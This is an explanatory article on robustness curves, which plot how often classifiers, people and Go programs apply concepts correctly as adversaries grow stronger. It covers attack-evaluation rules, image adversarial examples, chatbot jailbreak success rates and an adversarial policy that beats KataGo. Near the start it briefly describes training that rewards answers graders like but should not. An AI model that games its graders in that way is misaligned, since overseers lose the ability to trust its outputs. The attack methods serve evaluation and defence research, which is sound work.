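# Measuring how the reliability of concepts changes as adversaries grow stronger

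## What it means to plot a concept's reliability against an adversary's strength

For measurement purposes, a concept is a rule for sorting cases. "Horse" sorts pictures by whether they show a horse, "harmful request" sorts messages sent to a chatbot, and "true answer" sorts statements. People and machine-learning models both apply such rules, and models usually learn them from examples rather than from definitions. Both make mistakes, which can be counted by checking their answers against a reference standard, such as labels that careful people agreed on, facts that anyone can look up, or the verdict of a better-informed judge. Concept fidelity is how often a person's or model's answers match the reference standard on a stated set of inputs. The literature has no settled name for this quantity, and researchers report it, or its complement, as accuracy, robust accuracy, robust error or attack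 success rate.

Fidelity depends heavily on the set of inputs used to measure it. Suppose a cashier handles a thousand banknotes a day and correctly classifies 999 of them as genuine or forged by holding each one up to the light and looking for the watermark. A forger who learns this prints notes with a good watermark but everything else wrong. The cashier's fidelity on those notes is zero. The record of 999 in 1,000 didn't reveal this weakness because it was an average over the notes that customers happened to bring in, and almost none of those had a good watermark with everything else wrong.

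The forger is an adversary, meaning a process that searches for inputs on which someone misapplies a concept. An adversary doesn't have to be a person or intend harm. A program that adjusts a picture until a classifier changes its answer is an adversary. So is a training procedure that rewards a model whenever human graders like its answers, because it will also find answers that the graders like but shouldn't.

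Testing on more ordinary cases does little to close the gap. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) calculate in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that if a system fails once in a billion random inputs, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of catching even one failure. An adversary who knows where to look needs only one test. People who judge the outputs of a system more capable than they are may be facing the results of a strong search. If so, their accuracy on everyday cases is the wrong measure, and a plot with fidelity on the vertical axis and the adversary's strength on the horizontal axis would be more useful.

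### The robustness curve

Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, defined such a plot for classifiers. Take a classifier f and a case x whose correct label is y, and fix some way of measuring how far an altered case x′ lies from the original. At budget ε, the classifier fails on x if even one altered version within distance ε gets a label other than y. The robustness curve is the probability that a randomly drawn case fails in this sense:

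r(ε) = P( some x′ has distance(x, x′) ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y )

At ε = 0 the only permitted version is x itself, so the curve starts at the ordinary error rate. One bad x′ counts as a failure, however many harmless ones surround it, so the curve measures worst-case error. This error, r(ε), rises with ε, so fidelity, 1 − r(ε), falls.

The definition assumes that the alteration doesn't change the correct label. This is safe for small changes to a picture but not for large ones. Carlini and colleagues point out that an adversary who can shift every pixel by half the brightness range can turn any picture plain grey, and no classifier can do better than guessing on that. So beyond some adversary strength, the curve stops measuring mistakes about horses, because the altered pictures no longer show any. Göpfert and colleagues also define a second plot, the margin curve, which counts a case whenever the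 classifier's answer differs from its answer on the unaltered picture, whether or not that first answer was right, so a classifier that is consistently wrong does well on it.

Nothing essential depends on measuring strength by size of change. Let A(s) be the set of all adversaries of strength s or less, and define

F(s) = the share of cases that no adversary in A(s) can turn into a mistake

If t is greater than s, then A(t) contains every adversary in A(s) and perhaps others. If an adversary can spoil a case at strength s, one can also spoil it at strength t, so F(t) ≤ F(s). The true curve therefore never rises as the adversary grows stronger.

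### A worked example

Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, extend the definition to any measure of distance and read the curve as showing how far each case is from the nearest mistake. Suppose ten cases have distances of 0, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8 and 12 to the nearest misclassified input. The case at distance 0 is wrong even without an attack, so fidelity starts at 90%. An adversary with a budget of 2 can also cause mistakes on the cases at 1, 2 and 2, which lowers fidelity to 60%. A budget of 4 adds the cases at 3 and 4 and lowers fidelity to 40%.

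Now suppose the tester does not know the true distances and has to run an attack to find them. The attack misses the nearest mistake in two cases. For one of the cases at distance 2, it finds nothing closer than 5, and for the case at distance 4, it finds nothing closer than 9.

| Budget | True fidelity | Fidelity as the attack measures it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 60% | 70% |
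| 3 | 50% | 60% |
| 4 | 40% | 60% |
| 6 | 20% | 30% |
| 8 | 10% | 20% |
| 12 | 0% | 0% |

Both columns show the same classifier. At budget 4, it looks one and a half times as reliable as it is, and the difference comes entirely from the attack.

The same ten numbers can help interpret figures from other studies. Many studies report an attack success rate that excludes cases the classifier had wrong from the start. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) define the untargeted rate this way in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*. In our example, an adversary with a budget of 2 causes mistakes in three of the nine cases that began correct, so the success rate is 33% and fidelity is 90% × 67% = 60%. The curve can also be summarized by the area under it, which equals the average distance to the nearest mistake. The true average is 4.3, and the weak attack's estimate is 5.1.

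Compressing the curve loses information, though. Imagine a second classifier on which all ten cases lie at distance 3. It scores 100% at budget 2, where the first classifier scores 60%, and zero at budget 4, where the first scores 40%. Which of the two is "more robust" therefore depends on the budget. The ranking of real classifiers can also change with the budget. Risse and colleagues compared four hardened classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes. The one that had undergone adversarial training, which uses inputs built to make the model fail, had the lowest error of the four (38%) when the adversary could shift each pixel value by one step out of 255, and the highest (92%) when it could shift them by eight. In a larger comparison, *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) ranked 20 CIFAR-10 defences at a range of budgets,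 and 17 of them moved by five places or more under one common measure of perturbation size.

### Five kinds of horizontal axis

"Strength" has meant at least five different things on the horizontal axis of such plots:

- size of change, or how far the adversary may move an input from the original
- number of tries at each case, where one success is enough
- computing power, in search steps, queries to the model or arithmetic operations
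- general capability, as a benchmark score or a rating such as Elo, which comes from wins and losses
- training for the task, or how much practice the adversary has had at producing this kind of failure

Different measures of an adversary's strength have no general conversion between them, even when they all measure the size of a change to a picture. That size can be the largest change to any single pixel, the sum of all the changes, or the ordinary straight-line distance. Göpfert and colleagues proved that for linear classifiers, whose boundary between classes is flat, the three resulting curves of error against budget are the same curve stretched by a constant. The result does not extend to curved boundaries. In their counterexample, every point lies at straight-line distance 1 from a parabola. The error jumps from zero to one at a single budget under straight-line distance, while it climbs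 in steps under the other two measures.

If an attack works on a given request with probability p each time, and the tries are independent, it works at least once in K tries with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, apply this to a published comparison of two methods for getting a chatbot to comply with harmful requests. One method scored 89% and the other 31%, but the first had 392 responses per request to choose from and the second had one. With 392 tries, an attack with a 1% chance of working on each try has a 98% chance of working at least once.

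Converting a one-try success rate into a many-try rate with the formula requires knowing how the rate varies across requests, not only its average. Suppose one chatbot has a 20% chance of complying with any request on each try, while another always complies with a fifth of requests and never with the rest. Both average 20% on a single try, but after 50 tries the first has complied at least once with practically every request and the second still with only a fifth. Chouldechova and colleagues found a milder version of this when they re-ran one of the methods on two Llama 2 models. Single-try success stayed near 20% across most settings for how randomly the model picks its words, but success within 49 tries rose with the randomness because more requests had moved from almost no chance of success to a small one.

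The size of the change an adversary may make and its computing power are also separate measures of strength, and Dong and colleagues draw a curve for each. Their figures show that accuracy can vary widely at a single size of change. With the permitted change held at eight steps out of 255, one CIFAR-10 defence kept 56.0% accuracy against a simple one-step attack, 12.2% against an iterative version of it and 2.4% against a third attack that queried the model. More queries do not always mean a stronger adversary. Another defence, which adds random noise, kept 79.7% accuracy against an attack that could make up to 20,000 queries, but only 23.5% against one with access to the model's internals.

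General capability and training for the task differ even more from the other three axes, because they describe the adversary itself rather than what it may do. They can also vary separately, since a narrow model may have trained only against a particular defender that a highly capable model has never faced. Converting points of capability into tries or computing steps would require knowing how much searching the extra capability saves, which depends on the defender. The proof that the curve cannot rise is also harder to apply to these two axes. F(s) measures reliability against the worst of all adversaries up to strength s, but in practice an experimenter picks one model at each level of capability and plots the result. If the stronger model is worse at the attack that works, or declines to attack, the plotted line may rise. Such a rise reflects the choice of models, and F(s) may have fallen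 over the same range.

### Why a measured curve is only an upper bound

When an attack fails on a case, there may be no mistake within reach, or the attack may have missed one, and the result looks the same either way. The distance d(x) measured with an attack is never smaller than the true distance d*(x), so the measured fidelity curve lies on or above the true one at every budget. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) call the difference between a model's true risk and the risk measured with a particular attacker the model's "obscurity" to that attacker. They stress that a test on randomly drawn cases can overestimate or underestimate risk but is right on average, whereas a test with an attack errs only by underestimating it, sometimes by a lot. By changing the attack, they reduced an image defence's measured accuracy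 from 75% to zero.

Attacks sometimes miss for mundane reasons. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues found in *Indicators of Attack Failure* that the versions of a standard attack in the four most popular software libraries returned the last point of the search even when an earlier point had succeeded. One published evaluation had stopped its search after only seven steps, and another after ten.

A lower bound on reliability requires a proof. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) expressed a small digit classifier as linear constraints, some with yes-or-no variables, and used a solver to check whether any permitted change could make a wrong digit score highest. If the solver shows that the constraints have no solution, the case is safe from every attack within the budget, including attacks not yet invented. With changes of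 up to a tenth of the brightness range, the solver found a successful attack on 4.38% of the test digits and proved the rest safe, so true fidelity on that test set at that budget is 95.62%. Such results are rare. Carlini and colleagues note that exact proof often required too much computation even for modest networks, and that a proof covers only the listed cases.

The upper bound also leans on the reference standard being right. In the digit example it is, near enough. In chatbot studies a second model often decides whether an attack succeeded, and that judge makes errors too. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected success rate as

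measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Take a true rate of 5% and a judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%. The measured rate is 4.5% + 9.5% = 14%, so the chatbot looks worse than it is and the "upper bound" sits below the truth. Over many tries the judge's false alarms pile up just as real successes do. A measured curve bounds fidelity from above only where false alarms are rare enough to ignore, or where someone has corrected for them.

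### Rules for a trustworthy measurement

Because the error is mostly in one direction, testers should try hard to make the model fail. Carlini and colleagues recommend starting with a threat model, which states what the adversary wants, knows and may do. Without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivial to refute. Testers should assume the adversary knows how the defence works, just as cryptographers keep the key secret but assume the method is public. They should also use adaptive attacks, which are designed against the particular defence being tested. Attacks that succeeded against older models are tuned to those models, so their failure against a new one is weak evidence of robustness.

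Several of the rules check the attack itself. The attack's success rate must never drop when the budget grows, because the adversary could still use the smaller change. With no limit on the change, the success rate must reach 100%, since the adversary could replace the horse with a ship. Doubling the number of search steps should not find more successful attacks. If it does, the original search was too short. An attacker with full access to the model should do at least as well as one without it. If the attacker without full access does better, the defence is probably hindering the search without fixing the model's mistakes.

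When there are several attacks, the tester should take the most damaging one for each case before averaging over cases. If one attack spoils the first five of ten cases and another spoils the last five, each alone leaves fidelity at 50%, but an adversary who can use both reduces it to 0%.

Not all of this applies to people or chatbots as it does to pictures. For instance, the check at unlimited budget can't be used with a human judge, because no amount of argument is guaranteed to persuade one. Carlini and colleagues call their checklist neither necessary nor sufficient, and Pintor and colleagues, who automated some of the checks, warn that passing them does not rule out a stronger attack. They also report that later work found inflated robustness figures in 13 defences published after the guidelines appeared.

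One-sided error has a practical benefit. Scionis and colleagues observe that extra queries can only lower a model's measured curve. If a new defence's curve is already below an established one's after a test with few queries, a tester can reject the new defence without running the full test. This reasoning is sound but limited, because the established defence's curve is also an upper bound, and an attack outside the tester's collection might lower it below the new defence's curve.

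### Fixed defenders and contests

Each curve so far describes one fixed defender, a single classifier or judge, facing stronger and stronger adversaries. Outside the laboratory, defenders retrain on the mistakes that attackers found, add filters or get better tools, and the attackers adapt in turn. Dong and colleagues describe research on image classifiers as an "arms race" of this sort.

For the ten cases, raising the budget from 2 to 4 lowers fidelity from 60% to 40% if the classifier stays the same. But if retraining has meanwhile doubled every distance, fidelity stays at 60%. The case at 0 is still wrong, and the cases that were at 1, 2 and 2 are now at 2, 4 and 4, within reach of the new budget. The other six are out of reach. A chart of the contest over time would therefore show a flat line, although each classifier, tested by itself, has a curve that falls steeply.

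In a contest, fidelity depends on both the adversary's strength and the defender's, so a single line can show only one path through the possible combinations. Some researchers combine the two by plotting results against the capability gap, which is the adversary's score minus the defender's on a common scale. This assumes that equal gaps give equal results anywhere on the scale, so that a weak overseer facing a slightly stronger adversary fails as often as a strong overseer facing an adversary stronger by the same amount. Testing that assumption requires comparing pairs with the same gap at several levels of strength.

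## Image categories under growing pixel changes, in classifiers and in people

Image classifiers are a convenient first case because it is easy to state how much a picture has changed. A computer stores each pixel of a colour picture as three numbers, for red, green and blue, each between 0 and 255. In the most common test on CIFAR-10, the adversary may raise or lower each number by up to 8, so a value of 100 can become anything from 92 to 108. Researchers write this limit as 8/255. The test relies on the assumption that a picture of a horse still looks like one after changes this small.

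### How adversarial training works

An ordinary classifier learns by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its answers, so as to reduce a "loss". The loss is high when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability. Adversarial training does the same thing with pictures that an attacker has altered first:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ], where no entry of δ exceeds 8/255 in size

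Here x is a picture, y its label, δ the change, f_θ the classifier with weights θ, and L the loss. The attacker looks for the δ that makes the loss as high as possible. Training adjusts θ to make the average of this worst-case loss as low as possible.

Finding the worst δ exactly would take far too long, so researchers approximate it with a procedure called projected gradient descent:

1. Start from a random change within the budget.
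2. Calculate, for every pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss.
3. Move every value a small fixed step in that direction.
4. If a value is now more than 8 away from where it was in the original picture, put it back to exactly 8 away.
5. Repeat from step 2.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, ran this loop ten times per picture, moving each value by 2 each time. Suppose a value of 100 starts the attack at 103, and raising it always increases the loss. It goes to 105, then 107, then 109, which step 4 cuts back to 108. The classifier then trains on the altered picture with its original label. This makes a round of training take about nine times as much computation as usual.

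Training against attacks computed in one step instead of ten takes less computation but can fail badly. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), single-step training with a budget of 4/255 produced a classifier that kept 62% accuracy under attack. With a budget of 8/255, it produced one with 85% accuracy on unaltered pictures and 0% under attack. An improved single-step method avoided this collapse and kept 76%, 62%, 42% and 32% accuracy under attack at budgets of 2/255, 4/255, 8/255 and 12/255. Each of these four numbers belongs to a different classifier, trained for its own budget, because accuracy on unaltered pictures also fell from 89% to 71% across them. A single classifier tested at all four budgets would have a different robustness curve.

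### Progress on the standard test

The attack in these tests is usually AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that leaves the tester no settings to tune. It is harsher than projected gradient descent alone. The improved single-step classifier kept 51% accuracy at 8/255 against a 50-step version of that procedure and 42% against AutoAttack. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, runs AutoAttack on every entry and ranks classifiers by the lowest accuracy that this or any other known attack has left them with, which amounts to comparing their robustness curves at one budget. Some of its entries for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 show how the record moved:

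| Classifier | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| Oldest adversarially trained entry (2018) | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| Best entry from 2020 | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| Best entry from 2023 | 93.3% | 71.1% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) | 93.7% | 73.7% |

The 2024 model was still in first place in April 2026. MeanSparse, a modified version, scored 75.3% under AutoAttack, but a further attack suited to the modification lowered that to 73.1%, slightly below the original model's score. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counted 98 entries on this track, the newest from 2024. We can't tell from the leaderboard whether the problem got too hard or researchers moved on. CIFAR-10 is also an easy case. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, the top-ranked model on RobustBench is only 42.7% accurate under attack.

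Bunzel found that the robust CIFAR-10 models were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on unattacked pictures than ordinarily trained models of the same or a similar design.

### How far more computing power could go

Bartoldson and colleagues tested whether the problem was just a lack of scale. They trained eight classifiers of one design, with between 6 million and 316 million weights, on computer-generated pictures in the style of CIFAR-10. The pictures came from seven generator settings of varying quality, in datasets of 5 million to 100 million. They measured quality with FID, a score for how far the statistics of generated pictures differ from those of real ones. Zero means no difference, and the seven settings scored between 1.65 and 35.5.

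They then fitted a formula for the loss of a classifier with N weights, trained on D pictures. With their quality term written out in FID, it is

L = A / N^α + B(1 + FID)^ζ / D^β + E(1 + FID)^ε

The first term shrinks as the classifier grows, and the second shrinks as the dataset grows. The third doesn't shrink with either. Worse pictures raise the second and third terms, so each extra picture helps less and the lowest achievable loss is higher. The researchers fitted most of the constants to 40 runs on the best pictures, and fitted the two quality exponents, ζ and ε, to runs on three other sets. The formula then predicted the losses on two sets not used in the fitting.

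According to the fit, the previous record holder was too large for the computing power used to train it. A classifier less than a third of its size, trained with the same computing power on more pictures, scored 71.6%, compared with 70.7% for the previous record holder. The record of 73.7%, usually rounded to 74%, came from using more computing power.

More pessimistically, even with perfect pictures and unlimited N and D, the loss falls only to E, which the team put at about 0.5. This corresponds to a plateau near 90% in accuracy under attack. The team also put human performance at about 90%. Reaching that level would take roughly 10^30 arithmetic operations, compared with a little over 10^21 for their own record model. It would take some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of the time.

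This extrapolation is somewhat uncertain because it spans nine orders of magnitude and describes only one family of classifiers, trained by one method in 2024. A better training method would have different constants. The researchers reached a similar conclusion and called for better algorithms and designs rather than more scale.

A later scaling study, *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), reports that the average attack success rate falls by about 13 percentage points for every tenfold increase in a model's size. The average covers random changes, masks laid over the picture, and collections of corrupted or stylised images. Hardly any of these tests search for weak points in the particular model, so the trend provides little evidence about accuracy under AutoAttack. The fitted line also reaches zero at about 35 billion weights, so the decline cannot continue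 at the same rate beyond that size.

### When the altered picture no longer fits its label

Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that the floor exists because some of the altered pictures no longer showed what their labels said. AutoAttack had fooled their best classifier on 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures. Three members of the team and GPT-4, a language model that also accepts images, classified the altered versions of those 2,629. The people matched the original label about 64% of the time and GPT-4 44% of the time. Assuming both would have classified the other 7,371 correctly, which nobody checked, accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.5% for the people and 85.3% for GPT-4.

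So people also end up at about 90%, close to the plateau that the formula predicts for classifiers. The agreement is suggestive, but three raters from the research team are weak evidence for how people in general would do. The attack was also aimed at the classifier, and one aimed at the raters might have brought them lower.

The team then counted an altered picture as valid if at least two of its four raters gave the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. This left 727 invalid pictures, some of which showed nothing recognisable. For 39% of the invalid pictures, most raters gave the same wrong answer as the classifier, so the attack had in effect changed the picture to show a different animal or vehicle. Without the invalid pictures, the classifier scores 79.5% and people score 96.5%.

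The robustness curve's assumption that the correct label stays fixed therefore fails even at the standard budget of 8/255. Of the classifier's measured error of 26.3% at that budget, 19.0 percentage points come from pictures that still fit their labels and 7.3 from pictures that don't. Only the first part clearly consists of classifier errors, and the second should grow with the budget.

The measured curve is then no longer a safe upper bound on fidelity, because invalid labels make a classifier look worse than it is, while weak attacks make it look better. Dropping the invalid pictures only partly fixes this. For each of the 727, the attack found an invalid picture that fooled the classifier, but a valid picture within the same budget may also have fooled it. The true figure is still 73.7% if such a valid picture always exists, and 81.0% if it never does. Finding out would require an attack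 that searches only valid pictures, but nobody has a formula for whether a picture still looks like a horse.

If people relabel every altered picture and their answers are treated as correct, their own robustness can't be measured because they can never be wrong. Any experiment on human vision needs another standard for the correct answer.

### Altered pictures shown to people

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, solved this by using the judgement of people with plenty of time as the standard for people in a hurry. They showed 38 people pictures for about a fifteenth of a second, followed by flashes of random pattern, and asked them to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog. They made the changes by attacking ten networks at once, hoping that whatever fooled all ten would also fool people. For comparison,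 they also turned each change upside down before adding it to the picture, so that it stayed the same size but no longer matched the picture.

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, reanalysed that experiment and ran others without a time limit. In one, people classified single pictures as before. In others, they saw two altered versions of the same picture side by side and said which looked more like, say, a cat, even when the picture showed an omelette. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, compared image changes designed on an ordinary network with changes designed on adversarially trained ones, and gave 119 people nine animal classes to choose from.

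| Experiment | Viewing time | Size of change | Effect on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsayed and colleagues | 63 or 71 milliseconds | 32 out of 255 | Error rate 4 to 9 points higher than with upside-down changes |
| Veerabadran and colleagues, single pictures | Unlimited | 32 out of 255 | 13.5% errors, against 8.9% in the comparison condition |
| Veerabadran and colleagues, pairs | Unlimited | 2 out of 255 | 52% chose the version the attack favoured (chance is 50%) |
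| Gaziv and colleagues, ordinary network | 200 milliseconds | Straight-line distance of 30 | Very little |
| Gaziv and colleagues, adversarially trained network | 200 milliseconds | Straight-line distance of 30 | About 90% of answers no longer matched the original class |

The distance of 30 in the last two rows is measured with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. A change of that size, spread evenly over the picture, would shift each value by about 20 on a scale of 0 to 255, but the attack can concentrate the change in parts of the picture. Two unrelated photographs are typically about 130 apart, and people can still recognize what a picture shows after random changes of up to 30.

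Extra time mostly protected people against the changes built on ordinary networks. Elsayed and colleagues found that the altered pictures generally still looked like the right animal to anyone who could look at them properly. The changes may have hidden informative parts of the picture, which would explain the small gap that remained in the untimed cat-and-dog test. In the side-by-side experiments, people's bias grew with the size of the change, but neither answer was right. When asked what a single picture showed, people made few mistakes even with changes of 16. In the same kind of side-by-side choices at a change of 2, people made the choice the attack favored 52% of the time, compared with 85% for a network that had not been used to design the attack.

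Extra time did not help people resist the changes built on adversarially trained networks, at least in the range Gaziv and colleagues tested. The effect was about the same at 100 milliseconds as at 800. The attack could also steer people toward a chosen class, which they named in 60% of answers, compared with the 11% expected from guessing. People were still more robust than the networks and needed about twice as large a change for the same disruption.

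In 2018 Elsayed and colleagues offered two explanations for why more time helped people. People with time might be more robust, perhaps because the brain can send signals back and forth and look again. Or they might be just as vulnerable, but to attacks that the networks of the time couldn't find because they were too unlike a brain. The later results favour the second explanation. At the same budget, the same kind of search had almost no effect on people when guided by one network, but changed nearly all their answers when guided by another. A robustness curve for human vision based on the first network would have been almost flat, wrongly suggesting that people were robust. Gaziv and colleagues regard even their figures as lower bounds on how easily people can be disrupted, because their networks are still imperfect models of human vision.

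It is harder to say whether these people made mistakes. Gaziv and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the class of the starting picture. But if most viewers see a dog in a picture that started as a frog, and keep seeing it for as long as the picture is shown, one could equally say it is now a picture of a dog. The experiment gave nobody unlimited time, so it lacks the standard that made the 2018 result clear.

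Researchers also disagree about how much people and networks share. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) found that people's agreement with networks on adversarial images was weak, varied a lot between people and pictures, and fell to near chance once they controlled for factors such as which answers were on offer. People who must pick from a short list can guess from a colour or a texture. This objection is strongest for images that look like nothing in particular. It weakens the 90% result less, because changes of the same permitted size generated with an ordinary network had hardly any effect when people chose from the same nine answers.

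### Whether human-like vision makes a classifier robust

If adversarially trained networks find the changes that matter to people, perhaps making a network see more as people do would also make it robust. Hoak, Li and McDaniel tested this on 144 models in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*. They took each model's scores on 105 benchmarks, which compared the model with primate brain recordings or human behaviour, or measured its performance on distorted or unusual images. They then ran AutoAttack on the models at three small perturbation budgets, up to 1/255.

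A model's average human-likeness predicted little about its robustness, and even less as the adversary grew stronger. At the smallest pixel-change budget, similarity to brain recordings explained 9% of the variation in robustness between models, and similarity to human behaviour explained 6%. At the largest budget, they explained 3% and 0%.

Some individual benchmarks predicted robustness better, notably those that measure brain-like responses to texture and a preference for shape over texture when the two conflict. Hoak and colleagues consider this a promising direction for training. It may be, but with 105 benchmarks, a few will look predictive by luck. Some of the 144 models had also undergone adversarial training, which could produce both the robustness and the human-like handling of texture. Hoak and colleagues excluded seven models with a first layer designed to imitate the brain's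 early visual areas, because AutoAttack could not run on them properly. Earlier reports that such models are robust may have come from attacks that failed for the same reason.

Robustness doesn't guarantee human-like categories. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two adversarially trained classifiers confidently disagreed, such as one answering "lion" and the other "golden retriever". They didn't limit how far the pictures could be from any original. Sixty people chose between the two answers. Each classifier matched individual people's choices about half the time, while the majority choice of the other people matched them about 86% of the time.

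The first of those figures is weaker evidence against the classifiers than it seems. When two classifiers disagree and there are only two answers, exactly one of them agrees with the person, so their average agreement has to be 50%. A fairer test used 17 other robust classifiers that had not been used to make the pictures. They agreed with people 67% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81% of the time. Training against small pixel changes had not closed this 14-point gap, even though nobody had designed the pictures to fool those 17 models.

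## How superhuman Go programs misjudge surrounded groups

In the image experiments, people had to decide whether an altered picture still showed a horse, and sometimes it didn't. Go has a firmer reference standard, because the rules determine whether one player has captured the other's stones. The best Go programs also play far better than any human, so the game is a good test of whether very high average ability protects a concept against an adversary.

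In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the crossing points of a grid, normally 19 by 19. Stones of the same colour connected along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group comes off the board. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

Good players judge whether a group is alive (the opponent can't capture it) or dead (its owner can't save it) long before any capture. Many groups are in between and live only if their owner defends them in time. Misjudging a large group usually loses the game.

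KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. The program then looks ahead by building a tree of possible continuations, and each step that extends the tree is a "visit". With one visit per move, the network plays without looking ahead. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) estimate in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that KataGo is about as good as a weak professional with one visit per move, and better than every human from about 128 visits.

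### Training an attacker against a frozen opponent

Wang and colleagues trained a second program to beat KataGo. It played about a million games against a copy of KataGo that never changed, whereas KataGo itself had learned from about 57 million. The attacker could show KataGo's network any position and see the output, but it couldn't read the network's weights. Training worked as follows:

1. To choose a move, the attacker searched ahead, using KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies.
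2. After each game, it learned only from its own moves, since the aim was to exploit KataGo and not to imitate it.
3. Once it won more than a set share of games (half at first, later three quarters), it moved on to a stronger version of KataGo or one with more visits, up to 131,072.

The first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass while the attacker was ahead on points, which ended the game. The team added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and this attacker then lost all 1,000 test games. They repeated the training against the patched program and got a different attacker, which wins by capturing stones.

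The attacker plays badly from the first moves. Early on, it places a small group that looks dead, and KataGo surrounds this group with stones that eventually join into a ring. Over the next hundred moves or so, the attacker surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could still save the ring, often by capturing the small group in the middle, and Wang and colleagues think someone with a few months' experience might find the right move. But KataGo plays elsewhere and loses the whole ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often collapses only one move before the capture.

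The attacker plays badly against people. A novice on the research team beat it, and after more than 2,300 public games online it had a beginner's rank. The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the attacker. Elo ratings can't represent this cycle because they give each player a single number. A forecast based on the capability gap would have given the attacker almost no chance against KataGo.

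### Why rings cause trouble

Such rings are rare in normal games. David Wu, who created KataGo, suspects that the network calculates a group's liberties by passing information from stone to stone, and can't detect when the information has gone all the way round a ring. It would then count the same liberties several times and rate the group as very safe.

To test whether the shape mattered, Wang and colleagues compared pairs of positions that differed by one or two stones. The change broke the ring but hardly affected the game. In several pairs, many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards completely differently. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) found the same effect in a Go program of another design, in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. In a position that Black was winning, the program gave White a 79.9% chance of winning. When they swapped one stone to break the ring, it gave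 White 1.7%, which was about right. These results are good evidence that the ring causes the error, though not that double counting is the reason.

Other Go programs make the same mistake as KataGo. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two programs that the best humans almost never beat. A Go expert on the team learned the method from the attacker's game records and, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot on a popular Go server. The expert also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start.

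People had been playing against KataGo and studying with it since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness before. KataGo's concept of a living group was right in almost all natural play, but a trained opponent could repeatedly produce a class of positions where it was wrong.

### Win rates against search and training

These experiments measured how often the attacker won, and nobody counted how often KataGo misjudges a ring. The attacker needs only one decisive error per game, so a 97% win rate doesn't mean KataGo is wrong about 97% of rings. KataGo can also misjudge a ring and still win. In six of ten games the attacker lost, KataGo broke out of the trap, but mostly with moves that would have made sense anyway for a player with a big lead.

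The first plot keeps the attacker fixed and gives the defender more search:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With only 50 games, the last two figures are uncertain by more than ten percentage points either way. The decline from 97% is real but very slow. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

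More search corrects some of the errors, but it is not a complete defence. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo had made the losing move with 1,600 visits, from games against an earlier version of the attacker. KataGo found a winning move in two of them with 5,000 visits, in five with 50,000, and in eight with 500,000. The final attacker, which had trained against deeper search, set traps in which the capture came later, on average 8.4 moves after the decisive mistake instead of 6.4. In five positions from games that this attacker won against KataGo with a million visits, KataGo still chose a losing move after a billion.

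The horizontal axis of the second plot shows the computing power used to train the attacker, as a share of that used to train KataGo. At around 1%, the attacker consistently beat KataGo without search but won almost no games against KataGo with 4,096 visits of search. Its win rate at that search setting rose to 65% when the share reached 4.7%, 94% at 7.6% and 96% at 14%. Stopping the experiment at 1% would have made KataGo with search look safe. Tseng and colleagues later estimated that training KataGo had taken more computing power than first thought, which lowers the 14% to about 10%.

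### Defences and the attackers trained against them

From December 2022, Wu started a small share of KataGo's training games, at first 0.08%, from hand-picked positions with rings. By May 2023 the original attacker won none of 400 games against KataGo at 1,600 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved networks, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, still using rings but in a slightly different way.

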